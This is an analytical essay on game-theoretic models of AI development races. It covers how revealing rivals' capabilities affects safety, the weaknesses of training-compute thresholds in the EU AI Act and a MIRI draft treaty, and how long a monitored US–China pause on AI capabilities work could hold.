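*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

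A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. When µ is small, a weak team can easily win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but its chance of winning with an AI that works would fall slightly, to 49%.

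If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2. A strong team is more careful because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk to have a chance of winning.

If each team knows both capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead, Δ. The team behind can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its AI would then work with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It accepts defeat only if

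s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, unless its lead is at least e, in which case it can be fully safe and still win.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if they know nothing | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

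Learning the rival's capability makes an unequal race safer and a close one more dangerous. With these values, it raises the risk whenever the weaker team has more than half the leader's capability, which is true of half of all pairs. The gains and losses in safety would cancel out on average, but safety cannot rise above 1, so any lead beyond the one needed to reach 1 adds no safety, and the average risk rises.

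The first column matters less for monitoring because a monitor can't take away what a developer knows about its own results. Armstrong and colleagues thought this column came close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A monitor can move teams from knowing only their own capability to also knowing their rival's, and the effect of that depends on µ and e.

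| µ | e | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 8% | 23% |

The formulas for two teams imply that openness raises the risk when µ is above about 2.2 for e = 0.25, 1.7 for e = 0.5, and 1 for e = 1. Openness is therefore more likely to help when the teams mind losing less.

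The last row shows the largest increase, and the race there would otherwise be fairly safe. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner is possible only if both teams are weak, and for large µ the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ². When each team knows both capabilities, a reckless winner is possible whenever the two are close, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

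With µ = 2, e = 1 and five teams instead of two, competition is so strong that the risk is about 67% whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities.

### When the stronger team can lose

In that race the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

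1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not enmity. The number m is decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As luck becomes more important, two states that know they are evenly matched become careful faster than states that don't know their rival's capability, because they can see that a small cut in safety no longer wins the race.

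The switch at 6 applies only to those values of µ and enmity, and the harm above it may be small. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues. At these values, their formulas give a risk of about 49% with or without openness. If µ is 2 instead of 1.44, openness raises the risk from 30% to 38%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is useful early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, and dangerous near the end. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how long the remaining work would take, and its spending rose sharply. The advice is hard to apply because decisiveness can't be measured directly and a government may not know how close the race is to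 ending.

The historical cases give the theory mixed support. Sputnik fits it well, because the launch in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was further along than American leaders had thought, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later.

The missile race of the same period fits the model less well. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal without proving its claims, and the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that real openness might have prevented this. But in 1961 American officials learned that the United States was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Under the model, learning of such a wide gap should have made the United States more cautious.

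### Rivals who know they are behind

In both models, a team that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble. Other work suggests this depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weaker state facing a moderately hostile rival avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high, a wider gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the work. Showing a bitter rival that it is losing may therefore make it more reckless.

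*The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. Information about their relative positions could show two states whether a bargain is possible.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which reliable monitoring makes a leader more willing to wait when its rival is far behind, but makes close rivals deploy sooner. Suppose that deploying a powerful AI costs 1 and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 10. A leader with no rival nearby should wait until success is worth 12, because half of 12 covers the cost of 1 and the expected loss of 5. A leader with a close rival deploys once success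 is worth 2. It expects the rival to deploy if it waits, so it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way and considers only the cost of deploying.

Sharing the prize relieves this pressure. If the loser receives 40% of the value, the leader in a close race waits until success is worth 10. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds that full information could also speed up a coordinated halt, since each side would know sooner that the other was not about to deploy unsafely. Tan's result assumes that the rival will go ahead if the leader waits, and a commitment that both sides kept would change that.

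There is little direct evidence on how people respond to a rival's position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the chance that the player would lose everything after winning or tying. Players could see each other's progress and previous choice.

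Players tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that left out first-round choices.

The rival's last choice was a more reliable predictor. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance. Every pair could also see each other's positions, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have made players more careful.

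### Information about position and information about compliance

Most of these models leave out the main purpose of monitoring, which is to verify commitments. The teams in them have made no promises, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play a different role where agreements are possible, because states can then make their own restraint depend on what others do.

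Information about compliance shows whether a rival has kept its commitment, such as whether any of its training runs exceeded a cap. Information about position shows how close the rival is to winning, for example through its stock of chips or the quality of its unreleased models. The two are the same if the commitment concerns capability.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can either race or advance only as fast as safety research does. If either gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. With the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, restraint is worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once and 0.42 if it never notices. Hiding capabilities until release therefore makes restraint harder to sustain.

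Transparency makes this difference only at intermediate levels of danger. With the same rates, whatever the delay, restraint fails if the disaster rate is below 0.5 and can hold if it is 1 or more.

The race studied by Armstrong and colleagues can be extended to show when a monitor that reveals both kinds of information does harm. Suppose that two teams promise full safety and that a monitor shows them who is ahead. The leader has no reason to cheat, because it will win anyway. If its lead Δ is smaller than e, the team behind can win by cutting its safety by slightly more than Δ, which gives it about 1 − Δ. Keeping the promise gives it 1 − e. If it is caught in time, both teams go back to racing, which is worth (1 − e)Δ/e to it. Putting these payoffs into the deterrence threshold from the basic game gives

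d ≥ (e − Δ)/(1 − Δ/e) = e.

The monitor must therefore catch cheating with a probability of at least e, however close the teams are. If it can't, the promise fails and the teams race with full knowledge of each other's capabilities. At an enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Importance of capability (µ) | Risk with no monitor | Risk if the monitor catches less than half of cheating | Risk if it catches half or more and both comply |
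|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 23% | 0% |
| 1 | 56% | 42% | 0% |

In the first row, a weak monitor is worse than none because it reveals who is ahead without making the promise hold. In the second row, the same monitor reduces the risk even though the promise still fails. If e is 1, only perfect detection makes the promise hold, since a team that considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster has nothing to lose by cheating.

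The harm in the first row also requires that the teams did not already know each other's position. If they had learned it from spies or released models, a weak monitor would change nothing. Data on position can carry other dangers, such as revealing military secrets that help a rival attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests limiting this danger by keeping military computing away from training clusters. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that such data can also help with enforcement, since a lead gives time to respond to cheating.

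A compute inspectorate could reduce the harm by reporting only whether each side has stayed under the cap, but even that reveals something about their positions in the race. If both rivals want to train models at the limit, each can infer from a report that both have complied that the other is using about as much compute for its largest runs. They may conclude that the race is close, although one could still be well ahead because of better algorithms or data.

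## Limits on training compute when other inputs go unmonitored

A developer that stays under a compute cap can still pull ahead by using better algorithms or letting a trained model work longer on each problem. Rules that apply above a training compute threshold don't account for either, so they might push developers towards progress that outsiders find harder to see, much as nuclear safeguards on declared sites left Iraq free to do weapons work in other buildings.

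### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

The European Union's AI Act has the most concrete threshold now in force, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer takes on extra duties. Crossing the threshold triggers scrutiny, but the Act doesn't limit the size of a training run.

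The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). Unlike the White House accord, the Act has penalties. The European Commission can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

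The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban large training runs. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

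| Rule | Training compute | What happens above this line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | A model that generates text, images or video can count as general-purpose | In use |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes a systemic risk | In force |
| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP | The run needs approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | The treaty bans the run | Proposal |

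The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold but above the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give figures start their bans anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

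### Checking one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why rewarding what is easy to measure can backfire. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A teacher, for example, might divide time between raising test scores and encouraging curiosity. If the school pays for test scores alone, the teacher has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity.

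Suppose that an extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour away from the unmeasured one. An hour is worth 10 to the employer on the first task and 12 on the second. Ignoring measurement error, the best reward for an hour on the measured task is

10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4.

If an hour on the unmeasured task is worth more than 20, the employer does better not to reward the measured task. Measurement errors reduce the best reward further because they expose the employee to more risk.

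The school loses because the teacher does less of something useful, whereas a compute inspectorate loses if developers respond to a cap by doing more of something dangerous. In both cases, effort shifts only if the two activities compete for the same money or staff. If researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, a limit on compute also slows work on algorithms. But a cap on the size of individual training runs might still leave them plenty of room for smaller experiments.

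### When a tighter cap raises the risk

Suppose a developer divides a budget of 100 between compute, x, and algorithms, y, and its model's capability is √(xy). Without a cap, it spends 50 on each and reaches a capability of 50. Tighter checks reduce how much it can spend on compute without getting caught, and it puts the rest of its budget into algorithms.

Outsiders can see chips and electricity use more easily than ideas, so suppose the chance that they notice a dangerous project in time equals compute's share of the project's budget. The risk is the project's capability multiplied by the chance that nobody notices in time.

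| Most the developer can spend on compute | Capability | Risk if warning depends on compute | Risk if the chance of warning stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (it spends 50) | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 45 | 49.7 | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| 25 | 43.3 | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 21.8 | 20.7 | 10.9 |

Capability falls at every step. It could not rise, because the developer could already have chosen any of these mixes and preferred an even split. Substitution alone therefore can't make a cap counterproductive. The cap does harm here because the project becomes harder to notice.

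Mild limits offer the worst trade-off between capability and detection. Cutting compute from 50 to 45 lowers capability by only 0.5%, because the developer is still close to its best mix of inputs, but it raises the chance that nobody notices from 50% to 55%. Risk peaks at a limit of 25 and falls below its no-limit level only when the limit is below about 8.

The last column shows how to avoid this. If inspectors also watch research, or if enforcing the limit brings them into buildings they would not otherwise enter, the chance of warning does not have to fall. At a limit of 25, inspectors would have to raise the chance of warning from 25% to at least 42% to keep the risk no higher than it would be without a limit.

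The example leaves out one danger of moving money into research on algorithms. A training run uses up its chips' time, but other developers can copy a better algorithm and use it indefinitely. A cap that speeds up this research could therefore make later violations cheaper for everyone.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Algorithms improve even without a cap to encourage it. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, algorithms become 100 times as efficient in about 4.2 years. A run of 10²² FLOP, too small to need approval under the MIRI draft, could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

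Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues worry more about jumps than about steady improvement, because a treaty's members would have little time to react. The average rate of progress may also have risen since 2024, as AI systems have begun to help with AI research. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

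Developers can also add capability to a model after its main training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, a further round of training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this stage.

A model can also gain capability while in use, by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model does more work on each answer. The first model would be at ten times the EU's threshold and the second at a tenth of it. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. None of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* surveys imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model.

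*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both training compute and the compute used to run the model, through a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a developer that cuts the first a hundredfold and raises the second a hundredfold gets the same score. The paper calls this measure imperfect. One difficulty is that a regulator can add up training compute once, before release, while the compute used to run the model varies from customer to customer.

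Scher and colleagues note that if someone trains a model that is dangerous to use, an agreement will have to control use as well as training, which would require more invasive checks. Those checks would worsen the trade-off between transparency and security, since inspectors might learn what a government or its companies were using their models for. This is one reason they want a ban before such models exist.

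### Have developers adjusted?

The EU's threshold does not seem to have limited the size of training runs. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a ban, because a developer that crosses the EU's threshold takes on extra duties but can still sell its model.

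China offers a better test, because American export controls have restricted its supply of advanced chips. According to Just Security, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, may partly explain this. As in the example with two inputs, the shortage seems to have reduced capability somewhat and made other inputs more valuable. But developers everywhere want cheaper training, so Chinese firms would have looked for some of these savings even without the shortage.

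Distillation also makes compute harder to count. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a large "teacher" model and 2 × 10²⁴ on a smaller one that learns from it. The smaller model is well under the EU's threshold on its own, but over it if the regulator counts the teacher's compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting it, as the Commission's draft guidelines did. The paper warns that leaving out items such as abandoned branches of a project would let developers game the system. Even careful accounting is difficult when a company's model learns from a rival's, since the company may not know how much compute the rival used.

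Developers might also spread a run across many small clusters, a risk that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), another MIRI paper, describes. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, however, analyses a range of scenarios in which developers split up workloads to avoid regulation, and concludes that detection will probably work. The two papers are compatible because the detection method relies on what cloud companies can see, and a developer with its own chips doesn't need a cloud company.

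Stricter cloud monitoring could drive the customers it is meant to watch to unmonitored chips. Suppose that 80% of forbidden runs would take place on monitored clouds, which detect 60% of them, so the overall detection probability is 0.48. A stricter rule raises detection on those clouds to 90%, but half of the forbidden runs there move to unmonitored chips. Overall detection then falls to 0.36, only just above the deterrence threshold of 0.32. The stricter rule improves overall detection only if fewer than a third of the forbidden cloud runs move.

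The United States faces a version of this choice with China. It restricted rented chips in November 2026, which made compute harder for Chinese firms to get, but some of them may move to providers that the US government finds harder to monitor. That May, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that whether cloud controls are viable would depend partly on how much remote access they cover and how robustly the government can enforce them.

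### The case for keeping thresholds

The researcher Sara Hooker has argued that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Defenders of thresholds can accept much of this and still want one, because compute is a better place to intervene than data or algorithms, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a way to pick out models that may be risky and examine them more closely.

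The AI Act follows this approach. The Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify that, so developers can't be sure of escaping scrutiny by training a smaller model. It is tolerable for a screening rule like this to miss some dangerous models if there is another way to find them, but a treaty that relies on a compute limit alone provides no other way.

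The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. France and Germany want a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is among the experts who support a revision (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026) but does not appear to have changed the figure.

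Whether a training compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Suppose 10²⁵ FLOP was the right threshold in 2023. If the purpose is to single out the largest models, and their training compute doubles every six months, the threshold should have risen to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. If the purpose is to catch every model as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers in 2023, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it should have fallen to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The higher threshold makes more sense for a law about the newest risks, and the lower one for a treaty meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular capability.

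The MIRI draft would also restrict research on algorithms, so that revisions are needed less often. Similarly, the employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model can forbid some outside activities when it can't measure everything an employee does. Scher and colleagues would check the research ban through interviews and whistleblowers, and would have inspectors confirm that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

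Without such a ban, the monitoring threshold can't keep being lowered for long. If algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate, the MIRI draft's threshold would have to fall from 10²² to 10²⁰ FLOP in a little over four years to cover the same capabilities. A single chip capable of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could perform 10²⁰ operations in three days. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) similarly concludes that export controls and related tools can buy time but may not contain a capability permanently.

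## A monitored pause between two AI powers

Better algorithms can weaken a compute cap. A treaty could prevent this by pausing all work meant to make AI more capable. Chips would still pile up during the pause, so a government that broke it late could move faster than one that broke it early. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan asks how long two rivals could maintain such a pause when monitoring is expensive and misses some violations. The payoffs in the basic game (2.5, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.6) come from Gan's model.

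### A six-month lead and a year to respond

Gan's two countries are a leader and a follower six months behind. During the pause, both stop capabilities research and continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it reaches the leader's frozen position after 12 months, which is the leader's response window.

The follower needs more than six months because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader's discoveries, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. Suppose it advances by a each month through its own research, and also closes a share b of the remaining gap G by copying. It then catches a halted leader after

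ln(1 + bG/a)/b months.

If copying starts out about four times as important as the follower's own research, this formula turns a six-month lead into 12 months.

Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The estimate of the lead is reasonable, since Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023. The catch-up time is a guess, because no such halt has ever happened.

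### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

In Gan's example, each country values its survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4. If both pause or both race, they expect to share control equally, so each gets 3 unless there is a catastrophe. A successful breakout gives the country that cheats all the control.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Cost of developing or waiting | Payoff |
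|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| One breaks out: the cheat | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| One breaks out: the country that waits | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |

The leader proposes a monitoring intensity m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays 27m up front and then secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. When one country cheats, evidence arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is

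d = 1 − e^(−mw).

After a finding in time, the other country resumes the race, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The payment for monitoring is the same whether a country complies or cheats, so the deterrence threshold from the basic game still applies: d must be at least (T − C)/(T − R). Substituting for d and taking logarithms gives the lower bound:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

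With these payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. To have the required 32% chance of detection within a 12-month window, the countries need 0.0319 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average.

The payment matters when the countries decide whether to sign. Mutual compliance gives each of them C − 27m, and refusing gives R for free. If η stands for the cost per unit of monitoring (here 27), each will sign only if

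m ≤ (C − R)/η,

which is 1.5/27, or 0.0556. This is the participation bound. Any intensity between 0.0319 and 0.0556 can support a pause, and both countries prefer the lowest, which costs 0.86 and leaves each with 1.64.

A monitor that deters cheating in this model still offers little protection if a country cheats anyway. At 0.0319 findings per month, a breakout succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the participation bound, the highest rate either country would accept. Even at that bound, a breakout would succeed about half the time. The pause therefore depends on both governments making roughly the calculation that Gan makes for them, which a reckless or badly informed government might not do.

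### Paying for monitoring that deters nobody

Below the lower bound, the countries pay for monitoring and race anyway. The table is based on Gan's payoffs, a 12-month window, and the assumption that both countries comply whenever monitoring makes mutual compliance a stable outcome.

| Findings per month (m) | Chance of detection | Value of cheating, before costs | Cost of monitoring | What both do | Final payoff to each |
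|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.20 | 0 | Race | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 2.95 | 0.27 | Race | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 21% | 2.73 | 0.54 | Race | 0.46 |
| 0.03 | 30% | 2.53 | 0.81 | Race | 0.19 |
| 0.0319 | 32% | 2.50 | 0.86 | Pause | 1.64 |
| 0.04 | 38% | 2.36 | 1.08 | Pause | 1.42 |
| 0.0556 | 49% | 2.13 | 1.50 | Pause | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 57% | 1.95 | 1.89 | Pause | 0.61 |

At 0.02 findings per month, a country that cheats has a 21% chance of being caught, so cheating is worth 2.73 and complying is worth 2.5. Both countries therefore race, and each gets 0.46, compared with 1.0 without any agreement. The worst monitoring intensity is just below the threshold, where each country gets about 0.14.

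Monitoring reduces welfare here but not compliance, since both countries would also race without it. The loss comes entirely from the price of monitoring, since each country's welfare would stay at 1.0 if monitoring were free.

Governments that understood these numbers would reject such terms. The follower can see that a deal at 0.02 would end in a race, and it does better by refusing. So nobody in the model signs a deal with too little monitoring, though real governments could still end up with one.

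The two governments might reach a harmful level of monitoring by compromise. Suppose one proposes a monitoring level of 0.04 and the other wants none. Meeting halfway gives 0.02, which is worse for both than either opening position. Diplomats who treat some inspection as a step towards enough inspection could easily make this mistake.

They might also overestimate what their monitors can find. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that perhaps a million AI chips cannot be traced to an owner, and notes that public information gives little idea of how well intelligence agencies could find a hidden data centre. Suppose both countries pay for 0.035 findings per month but get only 0.02. As long as both believe the higher figure, both comply, because deterrence depends on what a potential cheat expects. If both discover the truth after paying, they race and end up with about 0.06 each. If only one discovers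 it, that country can cheat while the other still trusts the monitors. A government that has hidden chips of its own would probably be the first to find out.

The countries could also sign a deal with enough monitoring and watch it become too little.

### Why the response window shrinks

Gan assumes that the world's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme's own research runs twice as fast for each year it waits to start.

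The effect is easiest to see in a programme that copies nothing. Suppose its speed rises from 1 to 2 over its first 12 months. If it starts a year later, it begins at speed 2 and makes the same progress in 7.0 months, by which time its speed is 3. If it starts two years later, it begins at speed 4 and takes 3.9 months, ending at speed 5. The follower in the main example gets much of its progress from copying, which more chips don't speed up, so its window shrinks more slowly.

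| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff to each if both comply | Chance of detection if m stays at 0.0319 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | 17% |

By month 24, monitors could still deter a breakout, but each country would lose 1.80 to monitoring to protect a gain of 1.5. The least monitoring that deters cheating equals the most that is worth accepting when the window shrinks to 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. After that, any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating takes more from each country than it protects.

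Monitoring fixed at signing becomes too weak much sooner, almost immediately if the countries start at the bare minimum of 0.0319 and after about a year if they start at 0.045. In either case, a country that kept renewing the same inspection budget would end up paying for monitors without being protected. It would get little warning, because the follower stays exactly as far behind as when the pause began. A finding that takes ten months to arrive would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

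Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, or an earlier date for ending the pause. A treaty could also directly slow the growth of computing power by limiting how many chips each side adds. Both countries would have to give up much more, since they would want those chips for ordinary commercial use. The limit also wouldn't stop the safety research allowed under the pause from producing better algorithms.

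Compute has been growing a little more slowly than the model assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, whereas the model's six-month doubling time would have quadrupled it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. The real window might therefore shrink more slowly than in the table. If compute doubled every three months, the limit would come at month 10.9.

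### What moves the deadline

The table shows the deadline, which is the last month in which a pause can hold. It depends heavily on the price of monitoring and on how long a country takes to restart its own programme after a finding.

| Cost per unit of monitoring | Instant restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| 27 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
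| 54 | Never | Never | Never |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months. With cheap monitoring and an instant restart, it can hold until month 31.8, when too little time remains for a new breakout to succeed before the pause ends. Even then, it is far shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. Gan's test is meant for Plan A.

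The price of 27 looks too high if it covers only money. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each country 0.86, more than the 0.8 it would spend on racing at full speed. By contrast, Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, put the cost of the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. Nobody knows how many findings per month this hardware would produce, but two governments that can pay for a race could probably afford a lot of it.

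Gan's estimate of the monitoring cost could still be too low, because it counts only resources and leaves out the damage to a country's security if inspections reveal its secrets. Coe and Vaynman think this damage is the main reason arms control is rare. If it pushed the total cost per unit above 47, no pause could start. Countries' unwillingness to reveal secrets may therefore limit monitoring more than the resources it requires.

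Closer rivals have less time. Gan varies how much of the follower's progress comes from copying while keeping the lag at six months. When copying's share falls from 81% to 41%, the initial window shrinks from 12.0 months to 7.6, and the pause can hold only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country will pay for unless the price of monitoring is much lower. At half the price, such a pause could at least begin.

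When two countries have equal capability, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats, so monitoring can deter cheating only if a small lead isn't decisive. The pause can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, but it can never hold if the first six months' progress is enough.

The limit also depends on how much of the control the leader expects to win in an open race. If it expects half, the limit is month 18.9. If it expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from the pause and more from breaking it, and the limit comes earlier, at month 10.8. If the leader expects 45%, the limit comes later, at month 25.7.

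The countries can also make the pause hold for longer by making it safer. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty commits the follower to match the leader's safety research for as long as both comply, the chance of a catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third in Gan's simulation. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each country will pay for more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the pause can hold until month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the deadline still moves later as long as this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

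### How far to trust the numbers

The exact dates deserve little weight because, as Gan acknowledges, no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and small changes to those values have large effects. If a successful breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take 0.0578 findings per month at the start. That is slightly above the participation bound, so the countries could not agree on a pause of any length.

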